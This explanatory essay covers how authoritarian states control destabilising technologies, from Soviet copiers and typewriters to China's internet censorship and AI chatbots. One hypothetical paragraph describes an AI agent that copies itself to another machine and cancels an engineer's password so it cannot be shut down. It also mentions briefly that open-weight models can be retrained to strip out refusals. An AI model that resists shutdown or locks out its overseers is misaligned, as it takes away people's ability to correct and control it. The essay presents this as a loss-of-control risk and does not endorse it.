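# How authoritarian states govern destabilising technologies, and how national views of AI risk differ

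## Why some technologies threaten authoritarian rule

In an authoritarian state, voters cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and the government restricts organised opposition. The Soviet Union was authoritarian for most of its history, and China, Cuba and Iran are current examples. Some of these states hold elections, but nobody expects the people who really govern to lose power through them.

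Authoritarian governments repeatedly face technologies that promise economic gains but also make it easier for people to learn, copy or organise outside the state's control. Any technology with the second effect is a destabilising technology. The photocopier was one, the internet is another, and AI chatbots, which answer questions and write text on request, look like the next. A destabilising technology need not bring a government down. China has had the internet since the 1990s, and the Communist Party still rules. Much depends on how rulers contain the technology and what they give up to do so. Unlike photocopiers, AI also raises the worry that a system might act against everyone's intentions, including the rulers', and that no one could stop it.

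### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers in this position must choose between admitting a technology for its economic gains and restricting it to protect the regime, a choice usually called the dictator's dilemma. It is hard to say who stated it first. George Shultz described it as American Secretary of State in *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a speech to Stanford alumni in Paris that his department printed in May 1986. He said the leaders of closed societies feared losing control over what their people read and watched, but also feared falling behind in the industries that would grow out of computing. Most of them, he said, already kept their photocopiers under lock and key. He called their position an "agonizing choice" but wondered whether they had a choice at all, since future science would depend on access to information. Shultz was also arguing for free trade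 in technologies that American companies sold, so it suited him to think that closed societies would have to open up or decline.

Researchers soon took up the idea. In 1995 Christopher Kedzie, then a doctoral fellow at the RAND Graduate School, drew on a 1993 argument by a researcher named Builder. Kedzie wrote that a government that suppressed the new technologies would lose economic growth, while one that let its citizens use them would lose much of its control over political events. Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet includes the passage. In 1997 Kedzie used "dictator's dilemma" in the title of a study of communication and democracy. Kerr (2023), in *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, dates the "digital" form of the dilemma to the late 2000s, but the reasoning is about twenty years older.

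The argument has three steps: growth requires information technology, information technology pays off only if ordinary people can use it freely, and people who can use it freely will sooner or later use it against the regime. The second step is the weak one, because a ruler may be able to allow the profitable uses and block most of the dangerous ones.

*The Internet and State Control in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas, 2001) described two governments controlling the internet by nearly opposite methods. Cuba limited who could get online. China promoted wide access, then filtered what people could reach, monitored what they wrote and relied on them to censor themselves. Both governments also steered the network's growth towards their own ends. Such steering can mean online propaganda, government services that leave citizens more satisfied, or a national network that substitutes for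 the global one. *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas, 2003) extended the comparison to eight countries and concluded that the internet was not necessarily a threat to authoritarian rule in the short and medium term.

The statistical evidence that networks promote political freedom was weak. Kedzie had found that, among 144 countries, those with better network connections tended to have more political freedom, but he conceded that this did not establish which caused which. His latest figures were from 1993, when poorer countries had very little internet access. Pippa Norris, a political scientist working with newer data, found a similar correlation and thought that political change led to internet use rather than the reverse.

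In *Weighing the Scales*, Drezner (2011) argues that the dilemma still holds for authoritarian governments that want to get rich. A totalitarian government willing to forgo the economic benefits can keep the technology out. Singapore shows how well an authoritarian government can manage both growth and control. It courted foreign investment in information technology while a 1996 law required political parties, religious organisations and anyone with a web page about politics or religion to register with the broadcasting authority. But such controls always leak, and Drezner argues that a leak which hardly matters in an ordinary year can matter enormously in a crisis. The ruler must then choose again between a greater risk of revolt and a costly crackdown.

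The incentives to control a technology also change over time. Kerr describes many non-democratic governments leaving the internet fairly free at first, partly to avoid scaring off investors. The protest movements of the early 2010s frightened these governments and made restriction more attractive, while a growing global market in censorship and surveillance systems made it cheaper.

Kerr warns that the model treats a government as a single person making a rational decision, whereas real policy comes out of disputes between ministries, old habits and imitation of neighbouring countries. In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu make a related criticism of foreign writing on Chinese AI policy, which tends to explain every rule as a move to keep the Party in power. They argue that social and commercial pressures drive important parts of the policy, and one of their two cases is the system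 for preventing children's addiction to online services. The dilemma is a useful first guess about why an authoritarian government did something, but a poor final explanation.

### Why coordination is more dangerous than criticism

Rulers who can admit a technology selectively have to decide what to keep out. Angry criticism is mostly the wrong choice, though it seems the obvious one.

In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that his party had assembled in Bucharest, and the crowd jeered him. Film of the event shows his astonishment, and he was dead within four days. People who fear punishment hide what they think from their neighbours as well as from the police. The economist Timur Kuran called this behaviour preference falsification, and it had kept Ceaușescu from knowing how discontented people were.

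Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, worked out what this does to the value of applause. Let p be the chance that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always gets applause. An unpopular one gets it with probability q, and q rises with repression. Someone who hears applause should then put the chance that the ruler is popular at

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is 40%, applause raises the estimate to 87% in a mild regime where q is 10%, but only to 43% in a harsh one where q is 90%. The ruler and the opposition are equally uncertain. The ruler can call out the security forces, perhaps unnecessarily, or trust the applause and perhaps lose power. In the model, the harshest regimes always call out the forces because they have them ready and doing so has little downside. The mildest don't need to, because applause there is informative and discourages challengers.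 Rulers between these extremes gamble, as Ceaușescu did unsuccessfully.

The term "dictator's dilemma" is also used for a separate problem, after a 1998 book by Ronald Wintrobe. Repression makes people hide their opinions, so a ruler cannot tell how much support he really has. This problem would arise without computers, but it bears on technology because it gives rulers a reason to use criticism as a source of information. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, review research on how criticism can show a government which policies are failing and which officials are misbehaving before grievances become dangerous. Such a government has reason to allow a good deal of criticism and to focus on stopping communication that helps people act together.

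For example, suppose ten people live around a square, and all ten want the government gone. Ana will protest whatever happens, but the others will join only if they can count on enough people protesting with them. Boris and Clara each need two others, Dan needs three, Eva needs four, and so on up to the tenth person, who needs nine. On an ordinary evening, Ana protests alone and the police take her away. Nobody else protests, so the other nine appear to be content with the government.

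Now suppose Boris messages Clara that he will be in the square at six if she will. Boris can count on Ana and Clara, and Clara can count on Ana and Boris, so they both go. Three people are enough for Dan to join, four are enough for Eva, and by nightfall all ten are in the square. Their opinions have not changed since the day before, and the message contained no criticism of the government. Even a brilliant essay on the government's failings, read by each of them alone at home, would not have changed anyone's decision, because they already agreed with it.

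In a real town, people do not know one another's thresholds and have to guess from what they can see. Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, studied the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, from 1989 to 1991 and treated turnout as a signal. People who stayed at home learn from the size of one crowd how many others are unhappy, and some of them join the next. Drezner uses her work to explain why authoritarian states can look stable for years and then face a revolt with almost no warning. For a long time people keep quiet because others do, whatever they privately think. A small piece of public news can reverse this, and people then openly oppose the government because others do.

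A message's collective-action potential is its capacity to help people act together. A call to a patriotic march has it as much as a call to a strike, and a government may be wary of both, since people who have learned to assemble for one purpose can assemble for another. Experiments on Chinese social media have found that censors roughly distinguish messages with this potential from those that only criticise the government. The distinction is less clear than the example of the ten neighbours suggests, however. A complaint with a million visible approvals also shows people how many others agree with it. The neighbours all hated the government from the start, but where people are fairly content, criticism can create the grievance that coordination later needs.

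### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, sorted the instruments of control into three in a 2018 book, *Censored*.

Fear is the familiar method of censorship. The state threatens to punish people for writing, sharing or reading something, and punishes enough of them to make the threat believable. This works only on people who know what the state forbids, so making the threat draws attention to the forbidden material. Using fear against millions of ordinary users is expensive and makes enemies, so governments tend to save it for journalists, organisers and others with an audience.

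Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more tedious to reach without making it unreachable. For example, a foreign site may not load, or a search may leave out the page that matters. Anyone willing to install special software can still get through, but most people don't bother. They may never notice that anything is missing, in which case they have no reason to resent the government for it.

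Another method is flooding, in which the state or people it pays publish so much material that unwelcome information becomes hard to find or the conversation moves to other topics. A burst of cheerful posts on the day of a scandal can work better than deleting posts about it, because the deletion would itself draw attention.

A block that relies on friction can still work when some people get round it, although readers often take the regular reports of people doing so as proof that the block is useless. In the town square, Ana was always going to turn up. The government's security depended on Boris and Clara not hearing from each other, and a little tedium might have been enough to stop them. But friction depends on people not caring very much. When something frightening happens, they care more and put up with the tedium, and this is when the government least wants them to.

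### How a language model differs from a website

Censors developed these instruments for newspapers, broadcasts and web pages. A chatbot is different, and knowing how people make and run one helps explain why.

A chatbot runs on a language model, which consists mainly of a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to calculate what piece of text is likely to come next. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, a computer works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next fragment and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a bad assistant, because it may well continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers adjust the numbers again so that the model answers questions, using example answers and ratings of the model's own attempts. This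 stage also produces much of the model's refusal behaviour, in which it declines to answer or carry out a request.

The company then runs the model for customers, usually keeping the weights on its own computers. Its software typically adds written instructions that the customer does not see, and it may check both the customer's question and the model's answer against a filter. A government that wants silence on some subject can therefore press the company to change the pre-training text, the answers that post-training rewards, the hidden instructions, or the filters.

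A censor can read a web page, delete it, block its address and count how many like it remain, because the page exists before anyone asks for it. A language model composes new text for each request, so the censor has no stock of answers to inspect. An account of a famous strike might appear in reply to a question about history, a request for a short story or a passage to translate, worded differently each time. The censor must either have a machine judge every exchange or have the company train the model to be generally reluctant to answer, which will miss some forbidden requests and block some harmless ones.

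Liu and colleagues identify two further differences between restricting what a model will do and moderating public posts. Outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who made the request sees a model's refusal. Rules for models also affect ordinary work such as drafting, translating and organising, which the moderation of public posts never touched. For example, a model can refuse to help someone word an invitation to a meeting before they have published anything.

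Some of this favours the state. A company that runs a chatbot is a single point where access can be restricted, and it can record who asked what. Drezner similarly observed that the internet made it easier both to organise and to monitor people who organise.

Control over a company's AI service matters much less when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters. A copy on a private computer runs without the company's hidden instructions and filters, and the company gets no record of the user's questions. The copy does keep whatever post-training put into the weights. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models, including open-weight ones, refused political requests about China more often than identical requests about other places. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further to try to remove this reluctance. The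 largest models need expensive machines, which keeps many people from running them at home. Once copies are in circulation, however, neither the company nor the government can recall them.

### Two meanings of "AI risk"

When officials in an authoritarian state speak of the risks of AI, they may mean risks to the regime. *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng, 2020) describes AI as a gamble for the Chinese Communist Party. AI gives the police better surveillance, and a booming AI industry would bring the economic growth on which the Party's popularity partly depends. But the same boom could put many people out of work and threaten the social order that the surveillance protects. Chatbots that discuss forbidden subjects are also a risk to the regime. The Chinese state calls what is at stake "political security", meaning the safety of Communist Party rule, its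 institutions and its ideology.

The other meaning is loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. This danger is the same whether those people are democrats or dictators.

Suppose factory workers ask a chatbot to help them write a strike leaflet. The problem for the regime is that the chatbot does as they ask. The regulator can require the company to train the model to refuse such requests and to add a filter for words related to strikes. The leaflet is then either worse or never written.

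Suppose a power company uses the same model as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, and instructs it to keep the company's computers running without interruption. When an engineer tries to shut the agent down for repairs, it copies itself to a second machine and cancels the engineer's password, because a shutdown would be an interruption. The filter lets all its commands through because none of them contains a political word. Training the model to refuse strike leaflets did not make it yield to engineers, and even a perfectly reliable off switch would not have prevented the leaflet.

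If a state can make companies register their models, test them before release and withdraw them on demand, it can use those powers against either danger. The tests would have to cover both, because a test of a model's political answers does not show whether an engineer could switch it off.

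## The Soviet Union: copying machines and personal computers

The Soviet government controlled copying machines mainly by keeping them scarce. It owned the factories and offices and decided what to import, so people could rarely use a copier except at work, where someone could watch them.

This practice predated the photocopier. During the Second World War, the police issued permits for duplicating machines and printing works under the same system as permits for guns, explosives and strong poisons, according to a history from Russia's national guard, Rosgvardia (2019). In 1955 a young physicist, Vladimir Fridkin, built a copying machine more than three feet high. He received a small bonus and appeared on television, and colleagues came every day to copy articles from foreign journals. Two years later, according to *Putin Can't Stop the Internet*, the KGB, the security police, took the machine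 away and smashed it.

### Locks, seals and signatures

Western offices began leasing the Xerox 914, a fast, simple copier, at the end of the 1950s. The KGB could not stop Soviet research institutes from importing such copiers, so it supervised their use. Sergo Mikoyan, a magazine editor and the son of a leading Soviet statesman, recalled in *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (2001) that he needed signed permission from an institute's director or deputy director to copy an article, until they let him sign for himself.

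The "first departments", the secrecy offices inside Soviet workplaces, handled everyday control. They reported to the head of the organisation and kept in touch with the KGB. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) traces their rules to a manual of March 1948. When simple copiers reached ordinary offices in the late 1970s, anyone who wanted a copy had to fill in a stack of forms assuring the first department that the document contained no secrets. Officials worried most about national holidays, when someone might slip into an empty office and copy anti-Soviet material. Before each holiday they covered and sealed the copier so that any paper coming out would break the seal.

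People constantly evaded these rules. In September 1987 The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* described six Xerox machines in a locked back office at a Moscow newspaper. The official who gave permission looked through the material first, but the writer got round him several times by smiling sweetly, and staff let themselves in after hours. At Mikoyan's institute people bribed the printing section. When the director found out and strictly forbade it, the bribes went up. The KGB sent its own officers to try to enter printing offices without a pass, and they often succeeded.

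People mostly copied harmless material, however. Mikoyan remembered philosophy by Nikolai Berdyaev and verses by the singer Vladimir Vysotsky, and knew of no politically dangerous text from his institute's printing section, though he may not have heard of everything. A clerk might well have taken a bribe to copy poems but refused to risk prison for a political journal. If so, the controls achieved much of what the KGB wanted even in an office where nobody obeyed them.

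### Typists and carbon paper

Banned writing circulated anyway as samizdat, Russian for "self-published". People produced most of it on typewriters, making several copies at once by putting carbon paper between thin sheets. Readers who wanted to pass the text on retyped it.

A typist who could make five legible copies at once and type six pages an hour would need 50 hours for a 300-page book, or ten hours per copy. The Xerox 914 copied a page in less than seven seconds, according to *For Your Eyes Only*, a short history of Soviet copiers by the office-equipment company Cobb Technologies. At that speed, copying the book takes about 35 minutes. On these figures, keeping samizdat away from copiers made each copy take roughly seventeen times as long. This did not stop samizdat, because five readers who each retype the book produce 25 more copies, and there is no central press for the police to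 raid. Some underground periodicals also took the form of photocopied typescripts, according to the Project for the Study of Dissidence and Samizdat's entry *photocopy of typescript*.

The KGB could also match an anonymous text to its typewriter, because offices and shops had to give the local KGB a page typed on each of their machines. Mikoyan describes how the KGB traced a journal advocating "socialism with a human face" to the secretary of the director of a Moscow institute, who had let her son-in-law use her typewriter. There were only a few dozen copies, but five or six young people went to jail for a year and the secretary lost her job.

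It is less clear whether private owners had to register their typewriters. A Russian reader quoted on *Soviet Communism*, an amateur history page, scoffs at the idea. Mikoyan's account does not really contradict this, since the KGB could have built a file by taking samples from machines in shops and offices, without licensing their owners. The only typewriter Mikoyan knew of that the KGB could not trace was one at his home, which an East German factory had given his father.

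Romania under Ceaușescu required licences for typewriters. In April 1983 Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) listed new restrictions on typewriters among the month's events. Decree 98, issued that March, required private owners to get authorisation from the police and supply a sample of the machine's type, and banned them from lending it to anyone. The police could refuse people they considered a danger to public order. A type sample helps to find an author after a text has appeared, whereas a licence requirement can keep a suspect from having a typewriter at all. But it also meant that the police had to deal with every private owner, including those who used a typewriter only for everyday tasks such as writing invoices. The decree was still in force in December 1989, when a Bucharest crowd turned on Ceaușescu. The party had assembled the crowd itself, so people had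 not needed leaflets to gather.

### The personal computer

Much like everyone else, Soviet planners wanted computers to design machines, run factories and keep accounts for an enormous economy. In September 1985 secondary schools began teaching a compulsory computing course, although so few had computers that many pupils learned to program on paper. An article in the Portland magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) reported that Soviet leaders had committed to personal computers because they saw no alternative. It predicted that information would inevitably flow more freely as a result, and urged the United States to sell the Soviet Union more technology.

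In *Progress, Freedom, and Responsibility*, a speech at Harvard in September 1986, Shultz applied his Paris argument to the personal computer and the video recorder. He added that it might already be too late for the closed societies to catch up.

The gap was wide. In his Paris speech a few months earlier, Shultz had said that more than 6 million American homes had a personal computer. Nobody has a reliable Soviet total. Later estimates for the second half of the 1980s range from about 50,000 machines to a few hundred thousand, nearly all in institutions. The United States had tens of millions, including those in offices and schools.

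The KGB had good reason to dislike computers, which could store a banned book and print it on demand. Yet Siddiqi found that the first departments went on sealing copiers and printers over the holidays but for a time neglected the computers beside them, because a computer neither used nor produced paper. Forty years of rules had taught these officials to guard documents as physical objects. A floppy disk did not look like a document, but a person could use one to carry more than a hundred typed pages out of the building in a pocket.

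Western governments also contributed to the scarcity, having restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc since 1950. *Reagan and Russia* describes an American directive of March 1974 that prohibited the sale of the most powerful computers. Desktop machines became much easier to sell only in the summer of 1989. According to Compute!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989), the United States dropped its restrictions on computers roughly comparable to the IBM AT in July, and the 17-nation committee that coordinated Western controls followed on 15 August. Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* reported that the best models remained under strict control. For most of the 1980s, American officials predicted that computers would open up Soviet society while their government helped to restrict the supply.

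### How the controls ended

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Communist Party in 1985 and gradually relaxed censorship under the policy of glasnost, or openness. The copying rules lasted longer than much of the censorship they supported, and offices stopped sealing their machines only in the late 1980s. When the government allowed private businesses called cooperatives, it included the manufacture of copying equipment in a list of restricted activities, which appears in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity*.

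By March 1989 two photocopy shops had opened to the public in Moscow. Customers could copy anything that was not "anti-Soviet". ROCA's *Photocopy Shops Shun Religion* (1989) reports that both shops turned away Alexander Ogorodnikov, who published a Christian bulletin. The Interior Ministry announced the same year that it would give up control over buying, storing and operating copiers, according to Cobb Technologies, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*.

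The most likely reason is that the controls had lost their purpose. Official newspapers and magazines with millions of readers were already printing what samizdat typists had once risked prison to copy. The Wilson Center's *Excerpt from Protocol No. 182 of the Meeting of the Politburo* (1989) records that a paper that November for the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, proposed ending restrictions on the press and letting foreign publications circulate freely. By May 1990 there were a great many unofficial publications, and Miles (2022), in *The Problems of Perestroika*, notes that the KGB had put its own journal on the newsstands. Formal censorship ended that summer. Green Left's *Soviet press finds 'freedom' difficult* reports that a year later the obstacle to publishing was the price of paper.

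### Did information technology bring the Soviet Union down?

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, five years after Shultz's speeches. The timing made computers look like the cause, and Christopher Kedzie's correlation between network connections and political freedom seemed to support that conclusion. His abstract, quoted in gotze.eu's *The Emergent Dictator's Dilemma* (2001), suggests that the correlation might offer new ways of promoting democracy.

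It is unclear which caused which, and wealth and education might encourage both networks and democracy, which would produce the correlation even if neither caused the other. Kedzie's latest figures, from 1993, are especially problematic for the Soviet case, because by then much of Eastern Europe had changed its governments and then gone online. Poland and Czechoslovakia joined the internet after their communist rulers had fallen, so both count towards the correlation even though the internet cannot have caused the change of government.

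The dates inside the Soviet Union also count against the theory. Censorship was loosening well before the ministry lifted its controls on copiers and before Western countries approved the sale of ordinary desktop computers. The best evidence for the theory comes from August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power and Relcom, a small Soviet computer network, carried news and Boris Yeltsin's statements between cities. This helped the resistance, but Relcom was barely a year old, few people had access to it, and the coup also failed because crowds came out and parts of the army would not act against them.

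There are many rival explanations for the Soviet collapse. *Reagan and Russia* points to a shortage of foreign exchange that threatened living standards, along with chronic technological weakness. Independence movements in the republics broke up the union. *KO-OPS*, a history of the cooperatives, describes economic reform as a revolution from above, wanted by a small group of leaders while most people wanted protection from the market. The title of *Democracy by Mistake* suggests another explanation, that rulers' errors can lead to freer government. This fits Gorbachev well, since he had meant to save the Soviet system. Mikoyan thought the state had undermined itself by educating its people well and then fearing the ideas they developed.

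Better communication does not necessarily favour revolt, because people who can talk freely may also hear bad news about whatever would replace the government and decide not to take part.

Shultz saw technology as a motive for the rulers to open up rather than a weapon for their opponents, which is a more careful argument than the slogan that computers toppled communism. Fear of falling behind was probably among the reasons Soviet leaders tried reform. It is hard to say how much this fear mattered compared with the shortage of money, and the Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could learn whether it might have survived widespread ownership of home computers.

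### The price of rationing, and its limits

Mikoyan said the permission rules hindered researchers and many others in the bureaucracy. Economic statistics do not record the time people spent looking for signatures, but Siddiqi gives an example of the waste. In 1969 engineers returning from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris had the ordinary typists type up a report of about 350 pages. They did not know that a recent order had made all such reports secret. The first department demanded that they write the report out again by hand and give it to the secret typists. It accepted the existing pages only under pressure from the head of the enterprise, and every page was stamped on the back with a false statement that the secret typists had produced it. The historian Mark Harrison, whose work Siddiqi draws on, compares the burden of such procedures to a tax on government business.

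The state could bear this burden while copying depended on a few large machines. Each copier stood in a known room, belonged to an institution whose director answered for it, and relied on the state for paper and repairs. Six copiers could be kept behind one locked door. The Romanian police had to work much harder to license typewriters, which were small enough to keep at home.

Video recorders were beyond this kind of control because people kept them in their flats, where no first department sealed them before the holidays. Shultz had mentioned smuggled tapes selling in Moscow for up to 300 roubles. In June 1991 the deputy editor of a Soviet film magazine told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Moscow alone might have a million recorders, about one for every nine residents. They cost at least 6,000 roubles in the shops, but many people got theirs as a bonus from work, so state enterprises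 were themselves handing out the machines.

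## China's internet: a control system that was expected to fail

In 1994 China had about 1,500 internet users, mostly academics, who shared roughly the capacity of one American home connection. By 2019 it had 830 million. No government could lock away a network of that size the way Soviet offices had locked away their copiers, and many well-informed people concluded that no government could control it. President Bill Clinton said in 2000 that China's attempts to do so were "like trying to nail jello to the wall". The newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman compared the internet to a nutcracker that would open closed societies. Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won a Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody, called it "God's gift" to a democratic China. The artist Ai Weiwei reasoned that freedom would win because nobody could control the internet. These predictions looked badly wrong by the time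 the London Review of Books collected them in a review of two 2019 books on Chinese censorship, by the journalists James Griffiths and Kai Strittmatter.

For a few years, predictions that China's internet controls would fail had looked right. Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, opened in August 2009, and people used it to complain about pollution and corrupt officials. In July 2011 a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people. Officials almost immediately ordered the wrecked carriages broken up and buried. Hours later, after the official search had ended, someone found a two-year-old girl alive in the wreckage. Enormous numbers of people publicly expressed their fury on Weibo.

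The Communist Party had meanwhile drawn its own lesson from the Soviet collapse. A 2010 editorial in its newspaper, the People's Daily, blamed Gorbachev for ruining the Soviet Union and warned against copying Western practice on controlling the internet. The Party acted on this in 2013, when censors deleted the Weibo accounts of prominent critics overnight. In August police arrested Charles Xue, an investor with a large following, who soon appeared on state television from his cell, weeping and apologising. Under a new rule in September, anyone could face three years in prison for posting a rumour that "upsets social order" and draws 500 shares or 5,000 clicks. For someone with a million followers, that covered almost any controversial remark. Weibo kept growing, but mostly as a place for entertainment news.

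### From the border to the user's account

The Great Firewall is the system's outer layer, which filters traffic crossing the border, though people often use the name for the whole system. Since 1996 Chinese regulations have required international traffic to pass through gateways run by state-approved carriers, and there are few enough gateways to watch. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) dates the firewall's operation to 2003 and places it under the Ministry of Public Security.

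When a student in Nanjing enters the address of a foreign newspaper, her computer first asks a directory server to translate the name into a number. If the name is on the firewall's list, the firewall sends back a false answer and her browser can't reach the site. If the name gets past this check, equipment along the route examines the request for forbidden addresses and keywords, then examines the returning page, and can cut the connection at either point. Encryption hides the contents of the page but usually not the name of the site. The student sees only a page that won't load. During Chen and Yang's research, between 2015 and 2017, the firewall blocked 161 of the world's 1,000 busiest websites and nine of the top 20 news sites.

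She could get round it with a virtual private network, or VPN, which encrypts her traffic and sends it to a computer abroad that fetches the page for her. In 2015 VPNs cost between nothing and $25 a month, and somewhere between 1% and 8% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one. The government disrupted some VPNs every March, while the national legislature met, so it could evidently have done more during the rest of the year. Chen and Yang presume that it held back because businesses, especially foreign ones, needed the connections.

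Inside its borders, China controls the internet mainly through companies. Since 2000, commercial websites have needed a licence and other sites have had to register. Under a system of intermediary liability, the government can fine or close a site that fails to remove content it is required to remove, so the companies do most of the reading and deleting themselves. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that a single site employed up to 1,000 censors. It also cites estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors, and of at least 250,000 people who post comments on the government's behalf.

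This arrangement suits companies that developed under it better than foreign ones. Google agreed to censor its Chinese search results but became unhappy with doing so and withdrew in 2010. The Chinese authorities never let Facebook in. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which provide search, shopping and social media instead, cannot threaten to leave.

The companies also know who their users are. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires them to check people's identities before letting them post or send messages. Users can still appear under invented names, but the police can get their real names from the company. The police can get much more from Tencent's WeChat, which combines messages with payments, taxis and medical appointments. WeChat also limits each group chat to 500 people, which is enough for a family or an office but makes it harder to organise a movement.

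For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts set up their own social media site inside China, which only they could use, to learn how companies censor. They rented server space, installed a popular forum program and asked the supplier's support staff how to avoid trouble with the government. The program could hold posts for inspection based on keywords, the user's record or the user's IP address, delete posts in batches, and close the forum at certain hours. These features were all off by default. The staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users, from which the researchers estimated that Chinese companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

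Censorship methods varied more across sites than expected because the government let each site choose its own, and suppliers competed to sell better ones. The government was also vague about what sites had to remove. Some of this vagueness may be deliberate, since people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden.

### Which posts disappear

For their 2013 study, King and colleagues wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly whether they were still online. They collected about 3.7 million posts from the first half of 2011 on 85 topics, from an online game to the one-child policy, and analysed a random sample of 127,000. Censors had removed about 13% of posts overall. A topic's sensitivity made surprisingly little difference, with censors removing 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had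 rated most sensitive and 16% or 17% on the others.

The share of posts deleted depended on the kind of event people were discussing. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of posts on a topic and traced each to something in the news. When the news concerned a protest, a person who had organised protests, or a nationalist grievance of a kind that had caused them, the share deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than outside it. For bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual. The researchers then compared posts for and against the government. In three events with collective-action potential, including unrest in Inner Mongolia, censors deleted about 80% of both kinds. For three controversial policy topics, they deleted about 10% of both.

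The risk of crowds forming explains some of the censors' decisions that otherwise look perverse. They left up a post in which a blogger called the city government of Yulin shameless and inhumane and said all its officials had mistresses. After a man angry about housing demolition set off bombs in Fuzhou, they removed a post that condemned him and praised the government's compensation payments. They also removed rumours in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected people from Japanese radiation. The rumours had nothing to do with the state, but they had sent people rushing to the shops. The only posts the censors removed at a consistently high rate were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves.

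Downloading posts missed those that sites held back before publication. So in 2013 the same researchers wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, assigning them to accounts at random. The posts praised or criticised the government, and covered either collective-action events, such as a village protest over land for a golf course, or ordinary political stories, such as a new tax on rents. Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or criticised the government made no consistent difference.

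These two studies are the best evidence that Chinese censors care more about coordination than criticism, but people often overstate their findings. The researchers' definition of collective-action potential included any news about someone who had organised people before. Posts about an album Ai Weiwei released in 2013 therefore counted, though removing them could equally be described as silencing a critic.

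The data are also old. The last posts are from July 2013, weeks before police detained Charles Xue. When Xi Jinping later abolished presidential term limits, Weibo blocked "emperor" and "don't agree". A man from Shandong was imprisoned for 22 months for calling Xi a "Maoist thug" and a steamed bun, though neither insult would have brought people out to protest. Complaining about a city government is probably still much safer than complaining about Xi.

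### Automated censors and the shortage of honest data

In 2013 automated censorship worked poorly. Two-thirds of the sites in the experiment automatically held some posts for inspection, and this delayed 40% of all the researchers' posts. But the software relied on keywords, and a post praising an anti-corruption policy contains much the same words as one attacking it. If anything, the software held up more of the praise. Human reviewers then corrected its mistakes. Users got around the keyword lists with puns. They complained about "river crabs", for example, because the Chinese term sounds like the word for "harmonious", as in the official policy of a harmonious society.

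The big platforms have since adopted systems that judge text, images and video by their likely meaning. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, gives an example in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. In September 2025 live microphones at a Beijing parade caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a private message joking about immortality. It appeared in his desktop app but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague, whereas older methods removed a post after some people had seen it.

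Law also explains why such systems remain unreliable. They learn from examples of what to remove, but frightened people write fewer openly critical posts and disguise the rest. The more successfully a state represses speech, the fewer useful examples its systems have. Researchers call this the authoritarian data problem. Repression misleads the state's software as well as its leader, just as applause from frightened people misled Ceaușescu.

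Censors could partly remedy this by training their systems on posts from foreign platforms, where Chinese speakers are more candid, but people there don't use the same codes as people on Weibo. Law reports that in academic simulations of this approach, the extra data did not make up for the bias. Hiring foreign workers to write sensitive examples has the same problem, because they don't know the slang. So machines do the first pass and people decide the doubtful cases. In November 2022, protesters against pandemic restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no slogan for a machine to recognise.

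Law finds this reassuring and recommends that Chinese people on foreign platforms write plainly, so that they don't supply the censors with coded language. This may be too optimistic. In CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says that Chinese companies employ thousands of people to catch new memes and feed them back into the software, so a new code word may last days rather than years. Large language models should also have less of a data problem because of their pre-training, although they too will miss jokes invented the same day.

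AI also extends censorship to places where it used to be too expensive. Ryan describes how state-funded laboratories are building language models for Tibetan and Uyghur, which Chinese companies had little commercial reason to build. The models are meant to scan writing, speech and video for dissent or religious activity.

### Free access that few students used

The predictions of 2000 assumed that people behind a firewall would want to read what it blocked. To test this, Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students in November 2015 at two Beijing universities, most of them from one of the best in China. They set aside the 331 who already used tools to get round the firewall, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a fast VPN, free for 18 months.

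Of the students who received the VPN without further encouragement, only 53% activated it, despite six reminders. The rest weren't just ignoring their messages, because 86% of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Active VPN users spent well over an hour a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

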